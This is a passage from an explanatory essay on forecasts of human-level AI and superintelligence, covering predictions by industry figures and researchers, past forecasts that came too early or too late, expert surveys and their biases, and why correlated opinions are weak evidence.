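Other company heads have named earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk had predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, but when that date passed, leading systems still scored zero for storing new memories. Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027. The best agent completed 12% of a set of professional tasks in November 2026, so agents would have to improve a great deal in a year for his forecast to come true.

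Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, NDTV reports. He also called AI capabilities "spiky" and acknowledged that systems still lack some common sense. He thinks the important question is whether one system combines persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity skills. A machine could have all three and still fall short of superintelligence as most people define it.

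Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a non-profit group that forecasts AI. In April 2025 he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence follows around the end of 2027. By late 2025 he had moved his own estimate to about 2030. His argument depends on a fast feedback loop in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues did not yet find this kind of loop to be self-sustaining. He no longer has an AI company's products to promote, but his group's influence depends on people taking short timelines seriously.

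Ege Erdil, who used to work at Epoch AI, has expected a much longer wait. In April 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI might be able to do all remote work by about 2045. He argued that earlier advances had come with enormous increases in computation, that companies could not sustain that pace much beyond 2030, and that AI still lacked several abilities. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents. Predicting slow progress does little to help sell them, which is a reason to think his forecast is sincere.

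In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He had led work on self-driving at Tesla, where a car that drove well in a demonstration was still years from being a product. He said that each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. Someone who sees a system succeed 90% of the time may think the job is nearly finished when most of the work is still ahead. Scores on several tests have since risen faster than his estimate would suggest, but a high average score doesn't establish the reliability in use that he was talking about.

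LeCun gives no firm date for human-like AI, but he has made a testable prediction about methods. At Davos in January 2025, he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current type as the central component of an AI system. He has since left Meta and founded a company that works on world models, so he stands to gain if he is right. According to the Indian news service Jagran, in November 2026 he accused Amodei of similar self-interest, saying that Amodei exaggerated AI's dangers to bring about restrictions on openly released models, which would benefit Anthropic.

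Gary Marcus, who denied in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, has bet on his view. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks, such as writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. The bet favours Marcus unless AI's chance of success is above 91%, so accepting it shows only that he thinks the chance is lower than that. Marcus may also have an interest in the debate, because he writes books and a newsletter critical of the industry.

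### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 machines still could not reliably recognise a dog in a photograph. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer to beat the champion.

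The public's forecasts have also been too early. In GovAI's 2018 survey, *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person by 2026. Specialists were more cautious. When Oren Etzioni asked AAAI fellows in 2016 when we would achieve superintelligence, two-thirds said in more than 25 years, a quarter said never, and nobody chose the next ten years (Walsh, 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). Those ten years are now over, and very few researchers think that superintelligence exists.

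The deadline for Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast has not yet passed. Since 1999 he has predicted that a machine will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a strict Turing test by then. In that test, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours each, and the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. This is much harder than the five-minute conversations in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they did the real people. Many people ridiculed Kurzweil's date when he chose it, but Hassabis now gives almost the same one for AGI.

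### Predictions that came too late, or may have

Sceptics in the early 2010s also gave timescales. Allen and Greaves ended their 2011 article by predicting that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. In his 2012 column for Scientific American, Michael Shermer wrote that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. He pointed out that nobody understood how even a roundworm's nervous system works, and he distrusted forecasters who expect the greatest event in history to happen in their own lifetimes.

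Neither date can be proved wrong for a long time, but Shermer's reasoning has already weakened. Scientists still cannot explain the roundworm, as he said, but machines have overtaken experts at mathematics and persuasion anyway. The neuroscientists whose median date for emulating a human brain is 2125 were answering a question much closer to the one he had in mind.

Researchers have also underestimated progress on specific tasks. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2021 forecasters hired by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to rise from about 7% to 13% in a year, but it rose to 50%. The institute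 concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts were all about tests, though, where AI has advanced fastest. The 2016 edition of AI Impacts' survey also included physical tasks, and the researchers erred in both directions. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in about six years, but the robots that companies showed folding clothes in 2025 were still slower. They expected a machine to match the best students in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest, in about 34 years. In November 2025, some 25 years ahead of that forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, where the best student scored 90.

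### What a collection of old predictions shows

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The predictions differed considerably, but most often put it 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to be exciting but too far off to be proved wrong soon. Simon's 20 years and the 18 years from the newest AI Impacts survey to 2042 both fall in that range. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people tend to predict AI will arrive just before their own expected deaths, which counts against Shermer's suspicion about lifetimes.

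Their most-quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everybody else's, came from a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace reported that their data did not record who was an expert. They had misread a column about how each person had argued for a date, and they acknowledged the error. The variety of the predictions is still good evidence that most of the forecasters were wrong, because at most a few of so many different dates can be right.

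Most of those predictions were not based on a measured trend, while recent forecasters often start from one, such as METR's time horizons. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) argued that extrapolating from a trend can also mislead. He wrote that Moore's law held for decades partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it, and that nobody had done that for the other fields to which Kurzweil's followers applied it.

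Nordmann's example was communication between brains and computers. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts inferred that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020, but almost any curve can fit two measurements. If the rate grew by the same amount each year, it would reach about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If the rate kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would pass the speed of speech before 2014.

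Nordmann was right about the date. In 2023 two American teams used brain implants to turn paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text, at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. He had also argued that faster communication would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. The teams largely avoided that problem by recording from areas that control speech and training neural networks to recognise what the patients were trying to say.

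The surveys show that trends in expert opinion are a poor basis for prediction. Between 2016 and 2024, AI Impacts' forecast date for all tasks moved 19 years earlier. If it kept moving at that rate, the calendar would reach it in 2029. But the researchers whom the 2019 team questioned again had moved their date 14 years later in three years, and at that rate the calendar would never reach it.

### Who counts as an expert, and who answers

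An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had 170 respondents. Walsh notes that only 29 of them were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and that people who specialise in AGI may be predisposed to expect it early. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found evidence of this effect in a survey at three AI conferences in 2018. Respondents at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the other respondents and were more certain of them.

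It is unclear which group to trust. People who work on human-level AI know the most about it, but they may have chosen the subject because they already believed it was close. Staff at the leading companies see new models before anyone else, but they also have the strongest financial interest in them. Portfolio notes that these staff are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' survey, because their companies now publish less at the conferences it samples. Skill at building AI is also different from skill at forecasting, although AI experts did better than superforecasters on the mathematics question in the 2022 tournament.

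AI Impacts sent invitations to its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reflects a common suspicion that people worried about AI were more likely to reply to the 2023 survey.

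Grace addresses possible response bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Those who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. That is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not inflate the risk estimate, but it doesn't settle whether the dates are biased. The only relevant difference Grace mentions is that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did, which would make the survey's dates too late.

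### Why agreement is weak evidence here

If 1,580 researchers reached their views independently, the errors in their answers would largely cancel out, and the average would be very precise. But they read the same papers, use the same models and hear each other's predictions. Suppose the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* answers is then only as precise as the average of

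*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *n* = 1,580 and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about ten. Doubling the number of respondents would add almost nothing.

Nordmann described one way such errors spread. In projects that combine several fields, an engineer and a physiologist must trust each other's expertise, so each may accept a claim that a specialist in the other's field would question. AI forecasts have the same weakness when a neuroscientist relies on a computer scientist's view of machines, or the reverse.

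Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of human researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' closer agreement doesn't show that their estimates are better informed, because the models were trained on much the same text, which probably included published surveys of researchers. Of their explanations, 18% referred to polls, experts or forecasters, and Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments.

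Grace calls her survey's results rough estimates and does not claim that they are reliable forecasts. She argues that they are useful mainly for correcting false beliefs about what researchers think, and rough estimates are often enough for that. The 2098 date for all occupations counts against the claim that researchers agree AGI is imminent. Only four of the 103 respondents in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI could not be built, which counts against the claim that serious researchers dismiss the idea.
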